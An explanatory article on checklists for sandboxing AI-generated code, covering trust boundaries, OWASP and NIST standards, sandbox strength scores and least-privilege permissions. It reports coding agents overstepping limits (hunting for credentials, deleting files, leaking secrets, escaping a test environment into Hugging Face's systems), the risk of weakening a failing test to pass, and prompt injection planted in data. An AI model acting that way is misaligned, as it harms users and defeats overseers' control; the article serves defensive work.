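# Security checklists for running untrusted AI-generated code

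## Why is AI-generated code treated as untrusted?

Code is untrusted when whoever runs it assumes it may do harm, regardless of who or what wrote it. The standard way to run it is in a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts what the code can read, change, connect to and consume. Programs written by large language models now count as untrusted code. Chat assistants write short scripts to do calculations or draw graphs, and run them within seconds. Coding tools install packages, edit files, run tests and publish changes, often on a developer's own computer. A security checklist for these tools lists the controls (measures that prevent, limit, detect or correct harm) that operators should have in place before any generated code runs.

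Published guidance tends to treat AI-generated code as untrusted. In *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tells developers to handle generated code as cautiously as user input. The model follows instructions from untrusted input, so developers shouldn't trust the code it produces. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that use tools, describes the model as an "untrusted code generator". Generated scripts mostly do what people asked for, but following one request through the system shows where problems can arise.

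### From a spreadsheet to a chart

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of monthly sales and asks for a chart. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documents a tool that does this, and Anthropic describes much the same process for its own tool. The request crosses several trust boundaries, which are the lines between components that people trust to different degrees. A system should enforce its checks at these boundaries.

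1. The application combines the user's request, its own standing instructions and often some of the spreadsheet's contents into one text, and sends that text to the model. The first trust boundary is here. The user is presumably on their own side, but the spreadsheet may have come from a supplier or a download, and *SoK* classes uploaded documents, web pages and emails as hostile from the moment they enter.
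2. The model writes a script, perhaps twenty lines of Python, that opens the file, adds up the columns and draws the bars. Nothing has happened to anyone's computer yet. The script is text, and text deletes no files.
3. The harness starts the script. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out its chosen actions and returns the results. This second boundary matters most, because text becomes action here. Rempe (2025), in *LLMs Writing Code?*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises treating the model as an untrusted adviser and leaving the right to execute anything with the harness, which she calls the orchestrator.
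4. The script runs on a host, the machine and operating system on which code runs. OpenAI puts it in what the company describes as a fully sandboxed virtual machine, and Anthropic starts a fresh container for each request unless the caller asks to reuse an old one. (Containers and virtual machines are two kinds of sandbox, of different strength.) The third boundary is the wall of the sandbox.
5. The result comes back. If the script fails, the model can rewrite it and run it again until it works. If it succeeds, the chart goes to the user. The fourth boundary is on this return path, since the output of untrusted code is about to reach the harness, the model and a person.

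People tend to forget that the results of running the code also need checking. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a design that validates the result before passing it back. This is worthwhile because an error message can carry text that the model then reads as an instruction, and because a result can be wrong even when nothing crashes. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) warns of output that passes its checks but silently analyses the wrong electricity network.

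The retry in step 5 makes this small system an agent, meaning a language model run in a loop that chooses actions, such as running commands, and sees their results. Each run crosses the same boundaries. A chart may take two or three rounds, but *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for developers' machines, notes that one programming task may run installers, tests and generated snippets dozens of times a minute.

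*LACUNA* (2026), a system for running generated snippets inside a larger program, treats the compiler, the runtime and the program that calls the model as trusted. It treats the model, every snippet the model produces, and any outside content that reaches the task description as untrusted. *SoK* lists the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) among the components on which the system's security depends. This is consistent with distrusting the model, because the operator has to protect the weights from tampering that could undermine the whole system, but even an untampered model writes code that nobody should trust.

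### What the operating system checks

When the harness starts the script, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own memory and the identity of the user account that started it. A process can do little by itself beyond calculating. To open a file, send data over the network or start another program, it must make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and every program's access to it. The kernel grants or refuses each request according to permissions, which are rules about what each account or process may do to particular files, devices and connections.

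The permission check covers the account, the action and the resource, but not who wrote the script, why they wrote it, or whether the user would approve. If the user's account can delete a folder, then by default any script started from that account can delete it too. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* states that running a generated program gives it the privileges of the environment in which it runs. The project's harness pointed each program at a working directory and redirected its output files there, but the paper says this is not a security boundary. A program given a working directory keeps whatever permissions it had to access files elsewhere.

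### Mistakes, injected instructions and unauthorised routes

The simplest cause of a harmful script is an honest mistake. For example, a model asked for a sales chart might drop the rows with missing values and save the result over the original file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent, gives the typical case of an agent that assumes a resource is a test copy when other people share it. Vague requests make this worse. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives the example "prepare the directory for a clean run", which a well-meaning user might type and an agent could read as permission to delete a great deal. *LACUNA* treats honest mistakes as a threat in their own right, on the grounds that even a well-intentioned model is an unreliable programmer.

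Prompt injection is different because someone else makes the model follow their instructions by placing them in material it reads. In the chart case, a cell in the supplier's spreadsheet might contain an instruction for the assistant to copy other files into the output. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) measured how readily models follow such instructions when they complete code. Ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) produced completions with weaknesses of medium severity or higher in 77% to 92% of cases when insecure instructions were planted in the surrounding code, and in 2% to 5% of cases without them. Neither model size nor extra training on following instructions explained the pattern.

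Those models were writing insecure code, not running commands, and the best commercial models resist attacks far better. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The success rate rose to around 5% to 6% after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses, which is the more relevant figure when an attacker can keep trying.

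The remaining source of harm is a model that understands the task but, without any attacker involved, pursues it in a way nobody authorised. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began searching the machine for other credentials (passwords, keys, tokens or logged-in sessions that give access to a system). *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls this a problem of authorisation, not capability, because the agent can finish the job and do damage on the way. In one of its examples, three of four well-known coding agents destroyed an old configuration file.

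*SNARE* (2026) ran four agents with five models on harmless requests, 10,000 runs in all, and found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of tasks. *SNARE* builds and selects its scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the figure is not a rate for everyday use. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found agents changing unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and needlessly exhausting the machine's resources in up to 35.17% of coding tasks. The agents still appeared to complete the work, so a user who checked only that would miss the misbehaviour. Longer tasks leave more room for such failures. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had not captured.

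Anthropic also lists the risk that a model will pursue a goal of its own, though the company said it was not seeing this in practice at the time. Its more general piece on containment adds the risk that a user will ask for something harmful, out of malice or carelessness.

A request to delete a folder reaches the kernel in the same form whether it came from a model's mistake, a planted instruction or a plan that went beyond the task. Anthropic notes that if a credential never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whatever the cause. An operator can therefore write down limits without first predicting why a model might produce harmful code, which no one does reliably.

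Motive still affects how strong a limit has to be. Wang and Zheng say that their sandbox's memory limits are enough for buggy code that accidentally requests too much, and that stronger mechanisms exist for code designed to exhaust the machine. Since the operator can't tell in advance which kind a script will be, it is sensible to plan for the deliberate kind.

### What can be harmed

The chart script needs to read one spreadsheet and write one image. What else it could damage depends on what its process can reach:

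- Files. The script may destroy, alter or copy the spreadsheet, the rest of the folder, and any backups the same account can write to.
- Credentials. These are worth more than most files because they open other systems. In one *SNARE* example, a routine data migration, all four combinations of agent and model leaked the credentials of a live system.
- Other users' data. A hosted service runs scripts for many customers on shared infrastructure. Anthropic says that in its chat product the main job is to protect the company's own systems, and each customer from the others, since no code runs on the user's machine.
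- Internal services, such as databases and build systems that accept requests from inside a company's network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recounts an agent that tried to shut down processes across a cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped it.
- The computing budget. A script that never ends costs money and slows down everyone else. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists resource overload as a threat of its own.
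- Outside parties. A script with network access can attack strangers' systems from the operator's address, or publish information about people who have never heard of the operator.

### Older kinds of untrusted code

Running a stranger's program is an old problem with some well-tested solutions. Almost every web page delivers scripts that nobody reads before they run, and browsers let those scripts draw the page and contact websites but not browse the visitor's files. Programming courses run student submissions in automatic graders, which can cut off the network, stop the program after a few seconds and delete the environment afterward. These precautions make sense even when students mean no harm, because an accidental endless loop ties up the server as much as a deliberate one.

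Some AI products have relied on an older safeguard, the web browser, to confine generated code. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these tools closely, notes that Anthropic's first data-analysis feature, released in October 2024, ran generated JavaScript in the user's browser. Its successor runs shell commands, Python and Node.js in a container on a server. The newer version can do more, but Anthropic had to supply the confinement itself.

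One difference between AI-generated code and older kinds of untrusted code is that AI-generated code is new at each run. A website serves the same script to many visitors, so researchers can find a bad one and browsers can block it. A generated script may run once and never again. Student submissions are also new, but the grader knows the assignment and can set the rules in advance. An agent's operator has to set a fixed policy before the agent has decided what to run, and often can't know which rules will fit. Wang and Zheng give the example of a task that installs packages, which needs the network, and then runs tests, which should not have network access.

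AI-generated code also often runs without anyone reading it, even when human review is the intended safeguard. Many coding agents show the user a command and wait for approval. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. The company also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They may have been less careful because they were in a test environment and not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the numbers in support of an automated checker that it was making the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds the point about tired reviewers entirely believable but asks for more independent confirmation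 of the company's claims about prompt injection.

The largest difference is in permissions. A command from a coding agent can access the user's home folder unless someone has arranged otherwise, while a script from an unfamiliar website cannot. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* observes that many developers let their agents act without confirmation and with the developer's full permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent can do as much as one who has taken over the developer's computer. An agent can also have more permissions than the person instructing it. In OWASP's example, an attacker who has no access to a database tricks an agent that does into running the query. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

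The hosted chart tool largely avoids this because its container needs to hold little besides the spreadsheet. If the user's own coding agent runs the same twenty lines on a laptop with no sandbox, the code has permission to read every unprotected key in the home folder.

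## What makes a checklist technology-neutral, and how is one built?

A technology-neutral checklist states the results an operator must achieve without naming a product, vendor or programming language. "Scripts cannot connect to the company's internal network" is a neutral item. "Run scripts in container product X with networking switched off" isn't, even if it has the same effect. Neutral items still apply when the product changes, and an operator can use them for a hosted chart tool as well as for a coding agent on a laptop. The drawback is that someone has to find the settings that achieve each result on each system and check that they work.

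### Risks, controls, requirements and settings

"Security checklist" can mean at least four kinds of document. An operator who confuses them can end up with a list of concerns but nothing to test.

A risk list names things that can go wrong. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which Speakeasy's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* dates to 9 December 2025, numbers its risks ASI01 to ASI10. The most relevant here is ASI05, unexpected code execution. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, describes it as agents generating or running unsafe code during a task. Prompt injection is one possible cause.

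Other entries on the list cover related problems. If an ordinary script sends a customer's data out through an email tool the agent is allowed to use, that is tool misuse (ASI02). If it does so with a credential it should never have had, that is identity and privilege abuse (ASI03).

Hundreds of people contributed to the list, and its reviewers included people from NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos recommends remedies including sandboxing, strict limits on tools and approval for individual actions, but an auditor can't test "sandboxing" until someone specifies what the sandbox must prevent.

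A control catalogue lists measures to choose from. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue covering information systems of every kind. Open Security Architecture, which publishes reusable security designs, applies two of the SP 800-53 controls to agents. Under SC-39 (process isolation), a compromised agent session must not be able to reach another session's memory, files or connections. Under AC-6 (least privilege), each program gets only the permissions its current task needs.

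The catalogue is so general that operators have to select and adapt its controls. NIST calls a ready-made selection an overlay. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with supporting guidance, produced by tailoring a standard baseline.

NIST proposed AI overlays in August 2025, and the ones for agents are still proposals. The plan covers five use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST meant to issue a first public draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025, then continue one use case at a time. As of its October 2026 update, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, has draft text only for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts and doesn't write programs. That text is an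 annotated outline from January, which NIST (2026) intends to absorb into two later reports.

The page's title is also new. An executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the project changed its abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS. Older documents keep the old name. For now, anyone who runs coding agents and wants to use NIST's controls has to tailor them alone.

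A testable standard consists of requirements, each stating a result that an assessor can mark as met or not met. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is the main example for AI systems.

A configuration guide gives exact settings for one product. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, publishes one for Oracle's cloud. According to Oracle A-Team, a group of engineers at the company, the guide recommends replacing access keys regularly, commonly every 90 days, and a script can check compliance by reading each key's creation date. The rule is unambiguous, but a company on another cloud needs a different guide.

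An operator can use all four in sequence. Starting from ASI05, they might choose process isolation as a control, borrow or write a requirement for what the isolation must achieve, and then use a configuration guide to set up their product. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has announced a "crosswalk" that connects its guidance with other organisations' frameworks, which should make the first two steps quicker.

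### How risk lists get their order

Risk lists are often ranked, but the ranking involves a lot of judgement, so the top item may not be the best place to start. One example is OWASP's other well-known list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers all software built on language models, whether or not it runs code.

Every edition before 2026 relied on practitioners' opinions. For the August 2026 edition, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Custom classifiers found 6,639 of those records (86%) detailed enough to sort. Cyber Security News reports that the project weighted the practitioners' vote at roughly 75% and the incidents at 25%.

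With those weights, a risk can rank high on reputation alone. In an invented example, one risk scores 9 out of 10 in the vote and 2 in the incident data, while another scores 6 and 10. The first risk ranks higher despite having hardly any recorded incidents, because its total is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25 and the second's is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7.0.

Something like this seems to have happened with prompt injection, which kept first place despite few recorded cases, according to the Infosecurity Magazine headline *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the project's leaders as saying that the vote and the data "parted ways in specific, useful places".

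The voters may still have been right, because incident databases leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and they probably record flaws in published products more readily than one company's careless permissions. New kinds of attack also have few past incidents to count. But the vote could be skewed too, since practitioners may worry most about the risks they have read about most.

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. It rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, says in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on this risk.

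The ranking is a poor guide for anyone mainly concerned with running generated code. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks, as a harness does when it runs a script nobody has read. Respan reports that this risk fell from fifth place to tenth. Unbounded consumption, which includes runaway use of computing, rose from tenth to sixth.

The list's rankings average over chatbots, search assistants and other products. Many of these never run code, whereas a hosted chart tool mainly runs code. Operators can use the list to check that they haven't missed a risk, but they should prioritize the risks based on their own system.

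### AISVS 1.0

OWASP modelled AISVS on its older verification standard for web applications. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which run from training data to monitoring. The chapters on infrastructure, access control, agents, and logging matter most for untrusted code. OWASP also maintains a research wiki that describes the threat behind each requirement, ways to verify it, and known gaps in the available tools. According to OWASP, the standard is not a governance framework or a risk assessment method, and it recommends no products.

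Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is the baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 adds controls for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other organizations that expect sophisticated attackers.

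Each requirement also has an identifier. For example, v1.0-C9.4.3 is the third requirement in the fourth section of chapter 9, in version 1.0, and it reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." (To rotate a credential is to replace it with a new one.)

Leaving the version number out of an item's identifier can change what an audit report means. In a draft of the chapter *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, item 9.4.3 covered audit logs that reveal tampering, and item 9.4.4 covered credential rotation. An auditor who wrote only "C9.4.3: passed" could have meant either. OWASP now locks the text of each release and makes changes in a new one, so an identifier that includes the version will keep referring to the same text.

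The drafts also had 14 chapters, including one on privacy and one on human oversight and trust, neither of which is among the 12 published. OWASP probably dropped the oversight chapter because it had decided to leave governance to other frameworks. In the draft, chapter 9 covered the mechanism that makes an agent wait for approval, and referred readers to chapter 14 for an organisation's policy on which decisions need approval.

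The published chapter still covers human approval of high-impact actions, according to *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard's article for the assurance company LRQA. The article also lists tool isolation, limits on execution and kill switches among the chapter's topics. LRQA sells security assessments, which may explain Beard's enthusiasm for the standard, but the list of topics is easy to check.

Draft chapter 9 had three items that bear directly on running untrusted code, all at Level 1:

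- Item 9.3.1 called for each tool to run in an isolated sandbox, with only the file, network and system-call permissions that suit its function. (A system call is a program's request to the kernel.)
- Item 9.3.2 called for limits on each tool's processor time, memory, disk space, outgoing network traffic and running time, with a log of their enforcement.
- Item 9.3.7 said that a tool exceeding a limit must fail closed. To fail closed is to stop or refuse when a control breaks or a limit is exceeded, and here it meant ending the run instead of letting it limp on.

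Those numbers and terms come from the draft. Anyone citing the standard should use the ones in version 1.0, because editing changed some of the content as well as the numbering. For example, the draft item on credentials called for replacing them on a schedule and at signs of compromise, and for revoking them quickly, but the published sentence mentions only the schedule.

### Turning a product rule into a requirement

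Existing product rules are a good starting point for a checklist. Symbi, a software package that runs agents' tools in sandboxes of different strengths, has a typical set for Docker, a widely used container program. The rules limit memory to 512 MB and processor use to half a core, make the main disk read-only and disconnect the network. The network rule amounts to "run the code in Docker with the network mode set to none". An operator could turn this rule into a neutral requirement for the hosted chart tool in eight steps.

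1. Scope. Say which code, environment and period the item covers. Here it covers every script the chart tool runs, from the moment the harness starts it until the harness deletes the sandbox. This step also shows where a rule doesn't fit. The chart script already has its spreadsheet, but a coding agent that installs packages needs some network access and so needs a different item.
2. Threats. Write down what could happen without the rule. A connected script could send the spreadsheet to a stranger, query an internal database or attack another company. If nobody can name a threat, the item probably doesn't belong on the list.
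3. Control. Choose the type of measure. Removing network access altogether is the simplest here, since the harness can collect the finished image from the sandbox directly.
4. Requirement. State the result: "While a script runs, nothing in the sandbox can exchange network traffic with anything outside it, and no action inside the sandbox can restore access." The memory limit gets an item of its own. If both sat in one item and one of them failed, the record wouldn't show which.
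5. Test. Start a sandbox exactly as the live service does. From inside it, try to look up a domain name and to connect to a test server on the internet, a second one on the internal network, and the host. Every attempt must fail, and the servers' own logs must show that nothing arrived. The tester should first make the same connections from outside the sandbox, because a test server that is switched off makes any sandbox look secure.
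6. Evidence. Keep the dated results, the version of the configuration and the tester's name. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers*, which accompany a catalogue of AI controls, recommend detailed assessment records and set procedures for preserving evidence. A screenshot of the network setting is weaker evidence than a failed connection, because the running service may not be using that setting.
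7. Assurance level. Decide which systems must meet the item and how thoroughly to test it. A small internal tool might get the test above once per release. A service with many customers might run it automatically at every change, and one that expects capable attackers might also hire specialists to try to break out.
8. Revision. The Cloud Security Alliance advises reassessment at least once a year and after significant changes. A new version of the container software or the harness ought to count as significant. If the wording of the item changes, so should its version number.

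Docker with the network mode set to none may well pass this test, and so may a virtual machine without a network card. The operator can replace one with the other and keep the same checklist item, test and record of past results.

Rewriting a rule as a requirement can also reveal settings that nobody would have defended if asked. Linux divides an administrator's powers into parts that it can grant to a process individually. Symbi's Docker settings remove all of these powers, then restore the two that let a process change the user and group it runs as. There may be a good reason for these exceptions, but an operator who copies the rule copies them without learning why. If the requirement is that a script holds no powers its task doesn't need, someone has to explain the two exceptions or remove them.

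### Does neutral wording let weak measures pass?

Critics of neutral wording can point to the AISVS requirement that credentials be replaced on a defined schedule. An operator who replaces them every five years appears to comply, but under the guide for Oracle's cloud, the same credentials would be overdue after about three months.

The OWASP requirement doesn't specify an interval, though it could have said "at least every 90 days" and stayed technology-neutral, since that doesn't mention Oracle. OWASP presumably left the figure open because a sensible interval varies from system to system. In that case each organisation has to write in its own, and an assessor should question a long one.

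Differences in how a control works are harder to fix. Draft item 9.3.1 accepted containers, virtual machines and several other kinds of sandbox, which differ considerably in strength. For sensitive data, Symbi's documentation recommends a stronger barrier than its basic Docker setup.

It also matters whether the application or the operating system enforces a control. NVIDIA's red team notes that an application can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control any programs that command launches. A control in the operating system covers those programs too. An operator with the first kind of control and an operator with the second would both tick a box labelled "network access restricted".

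One remedy is to state how hard the control must be to bypass. In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a developer who writes as georgebuilds complains that "sandboxed" can mean anything from a virtual machine to a read-only option on a folder, and offers a way to score sandboxes instead. The taxonomy dates from March 2026, according to *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder.

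The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4, a separate score for how finely the operator can adjust it, and a note of the systems it runs on. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the full scoring guide, defines the strength scores as follows, shown here with examples for the network layer.

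| Strength | How the control works | Example for the network layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces it | The code can connect to anything |
| 1 | The code can ignore it, avoid it or turn it off | A setting asks programs to send their traffic through a filter |
| 2 | Separate software enforces it; the code can't get around it from inside, but the operator can reconfigure it | The system redirects all traffic through a filter |
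| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and not even the operator can loosen it during the session | The kernel refuses the connection |
| 4 | The thing to protect isn't there | The sandbox has no network device |

Most of the weak measures that satisfy neutral wording are at strength 1. A control scores 1, however sophisticated it is, if the code can opt out of it, and any built-in override also caps the score at 1. An operator can therefore add "enforced at strength 3 or higher" to the chart tool's requirement. A setting that programs can ignore then fails, and the requirement still names no product.

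A sandbox without a network device normally scores 4 on the network layer, but the taxonomy caps a layer's score at that of the isolation it depends on. The cap applies to containers because code that escapes the container also gains network access. A plain container scores 2 for isolation, and one that also filters the code's system calls scores 3. The Docker setup in the Symbi example has such a filter, so its network control scores 3 and would just meet the stricter requirement, while a plain container would be capped at 2 and fall short.

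These scores are easy to confuse with AISVS levels, which also use small numbers. An AISVS level indicates which systems should meet a requirement, while a strength score describes how hard a control is to bypass. For example, the draft's Level 1 requirement on tool isolation applies to every system, and an operator could meet it with a container of strength 2 or a virtual machine of strength 4.

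The taxonomy also combines scores from several layers to judge whether a sandbox addresses a threat. Data theft counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, and as partly addressed if one or two of them do. georgebuilds scores E2B, a commercial sandbox service, at 4 for files, 2 for network and 1 for credentials, because the code can read any secrets given to the sandbox. E2B therefore only partly addresses data theft, even though its isolation from the host scores 4. georgebuilds says the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, and that it gives a false sense of security.

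No product scored well on every layer, so the taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. Taking the higher score may be optimistic, because two products can interfere with each other and the rule about dependence on isolation still applies to the combination. The scoring guide suggests testing the combined environment.

The taxonomy also warrants caution because it is largely one developer's project, and its first version is marked as awaiting community review. The scores describe what a product can do once configured, so an operator who leaves a network filter off has a weaker sandbox than the published score suggests. TechRadar's author, who likes the scale, notes that nearly all the scores for the first 26 products came from documentation, not testing. The project supplies a program that tests a sandbox from inside, but it can't detect monitoring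 that runs outside, and it reports some virtual machines as having no isolation.

He also finds two gaps in the taxonomy. It has no layer for responding to a sandbox failure, such as by shutting everything down or replacing exposed credentials, and its logging layer doesn't cover how quickly an alert reaches a person.

A strength score also can't reveal a flaw in a control, because it describes only the kind of enforcement. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Working from public accounts, the TechRadar article found nothing about the environment's resource limits or file access and no description of how its isolation worked. It rated the network control as probably a 2. That control was a single filter through which all traffic had to pass, and it failed because of a flaw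 in the filter itself. An operator whose network control is rated 2, or even 4, therefore still has to run the connection test.

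## What should the code be allowed to do?

A connection test can only check a limit that somebody has already chosen. To choose it, an operator has to work out which files the code needs to read or change, which commands it needs to run, and when it stops needing them.

### Three principles from 1975

Three of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper about computers shared by many people, help with these choices. Saltzer and Schroeder meant the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be sound, but someone should find out why it breaks it.

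Least privilege, which NIST's catalogue also includes, limits a program to the permissions its task needs, mainly to reduce the damage from accidents and errors. Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization*, a course page, adds that a program should hold each permission only as long as it needs it.

Default deny, called fail-safe defaults in the 1975 paper, means blocking anything the rules don't explicitly allow. It makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone leaves a necessary file off an allowlist, the program stops and they soon find out, whereas if they leave a sensitive file off a blocklist, the program can read it and nobody may ever notice.

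Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

Each principle converts into a checklist item with a test:

| Principle | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A run can use only the files and commands its task needs, and loses each permission when the need ends | Put a harmless decoy file in the home folder and try to read it from inside the sandbox. After the task ends, try to change a file that the run could change earlier |
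| Default deny | The system refuses any action that no rule allows | Add a new tool without writing a rule for it, then try to use it |
| Complete mediation | Software outside the model checks every access against the permissions in force at that moment, whichever program makes the attempt | Try the same forbidden read through every available tool, and through a program that a command starts. Withdraw a permission partway through a run and try again |

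Complete mediation is probably the easiest of the three to get wrong, because a single unchecked route defeats it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the automated checker in Anthropic's coding agent, found that the checker did not monitor file edits. Anthropic had reported that the checker missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped. The independent test found a much higher rate, particularly because of the unmonitored edits. The testers used deliberately ambiguous tasks, which must account for some of the difference, but unmonitored edits would be a gap on any task.

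### Permissions for fixing one failing test

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "fix a failing test in this repository". (A repository is the folder that holds a project's code and the history of its changes.) In this invented example the project is an online shop, and the failing test checks that a discount can't push a price below zero. The permissions might look like this:

| | From the start | On request | Never during this task |
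|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The shop's source code and tests, and the libraries it uses | Documentation kept outside the repository | Other projects, the rest of the home folder, files that contain credentials |
| Write | The pricing module and a temporary folder | Other source files, the failing test | Configuration files, the project's history |
| Run | The project's tests, and commands that search files | Tools that rewrite many files at once, such as a code formatter | Commands that install packages or publish changes |

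All of these permissions end when the tests pass, the developer cancels the task or the time limit runs out.

The agent has broad read access within the repository because it may need to see the code that calls the pricing module. Outside the repository, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends allowing only strictly necessary reads, ideally only while the sandbox is starting.

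Editing a failing test is in the middle column because an agent could make the test pass by removing the check. Sometimes the test is wrong, so the agent should be able to ask the developer for permission to change it.

Write permission can also be too broad. Anthropic offers three settings for folders that users share with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The last would suit the pricing module, though an agent can still ruin a file by overwriting it.

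The list of allowed commands gives less protection than it seems to. Running the tests runs whatever the agent has just written in the pricing module, so permission to run the tests is in effect permission to run any code. The limits on files and network access must therefore apply to that code too. NVIDIA expects such limits, when the operating system enforces them, to make lists of forbidden commands mostly redundant, although the lists can still help if the sandbox is badly configured.

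NVIDIA's own scheme is less strict than the table. The agent can read and write anywhere in its workspace (the folder it is working on) except for configuration files. The organisation lists critical files outside the workspace that the agent can never access, even with a user's approval. It can allow particular operations in advance, and everything else needs approval case by case. This is probably the better starting point for most repositories, because the developer can check changes against the project's history and undo a bad edit. The stricter table is worth the extra work where a stray edit would do serious damage or be hard to spot.

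### Configuration and start-up files

NVIDIA's ban on changing configuration files applies even inside the workspace, and nobody can lift it by clicking "approve". If a configuration file has to change, the user edits it by hand.

These files need a separate rule because trusted programs outside the sandbox may act on them later. A terminal runs its start-up file whenever the user opens a new window. Many coding agents have hooks, commands that run automatically at set moments, such as when the user submits a request. According to NVIDIA, hooks often run outside the sandbox.

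In the shop example, suppose a planted instruction leads the agent to add a command to the project's settings. The settings are in the workspace, so an ordinary limit on writing allows the change. After the harness deletes the sandbox, the developer opens the project, and a trusted program reads the settings and runs the command with the developer's full permissions. The untrusted code has then run outside the sandbox without the sandbox failing. If the developer has shared the repository, the same thing can happen to colleagues.

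Some of these files contain instructions for the model instead of commands. Agents commonly read a project's instruction file at the start of each session, and Anthropic warns that an instruction planted there comes back each time. A checklist item should cover both kinds of file: "Nothing in the sandbox can create or change a file that programs outside it run or follow automatically, and no approval can override this."

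A stranger's repository may already contain harmful settings when the agent opens it. Anthropic's coding agent asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the company received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed, because the agent was already processing the project's files. Anthropic fixed them by making the agent wait for the user's answer. Other operators can test for the same fault by putting a harmless marker command in a project's settings, opening the project, declining to trust it, and checking that the command never ran.

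The ban on changing settings doesn't cover everything that will run outside the sandbox, since the developer will eventually run the repaired pricing module there too. But developers expect to review source code and they choose when to run it, whereas a setting can take effect without anyone choosing it. When a repair needs a new setting, the agent can't make the change itself, but it can put the proposed change in its answer for the developer to copy, which is a small nuisance.

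### Why the model shouldn't decide

It's worth writing these rules into the model's instructions, since a model that knows them should waste less time on actions that the system will refuse, but instructions aren't enough. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out that written security guidance works only through the model, so text that the model reads later can override it. They compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer and the software around the model to the kernel, which decides whether to allow what the user asks for.

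The checking software also needs to be separated from whatever it guards against. Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose assistants that users can extend with add-ons. All four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could presumably bypass the file checks too. The study excluded coding agents, which it describes as more tightly controlled.

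Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, puts compliance with policy at 48% when only the model's own judgement restricts what an agent does. That figure must depend heavily on which agents and policies are tested, so it is weak evidence of how often a model's judgement falls short.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* gives agent platforms a common way to move the decision out of the model. It defines where a platform should provide hooks, which are points where separate software can step in while the agent is working, and how that software can enforce a policy there. The policy might allow a command, refuse it, or send it to a person. Policies are declarative, meaning an operator writes the rule and each platform carries it out. The shop could keep its rule about configuration files when it switched to another agent if both agents supported the standard.

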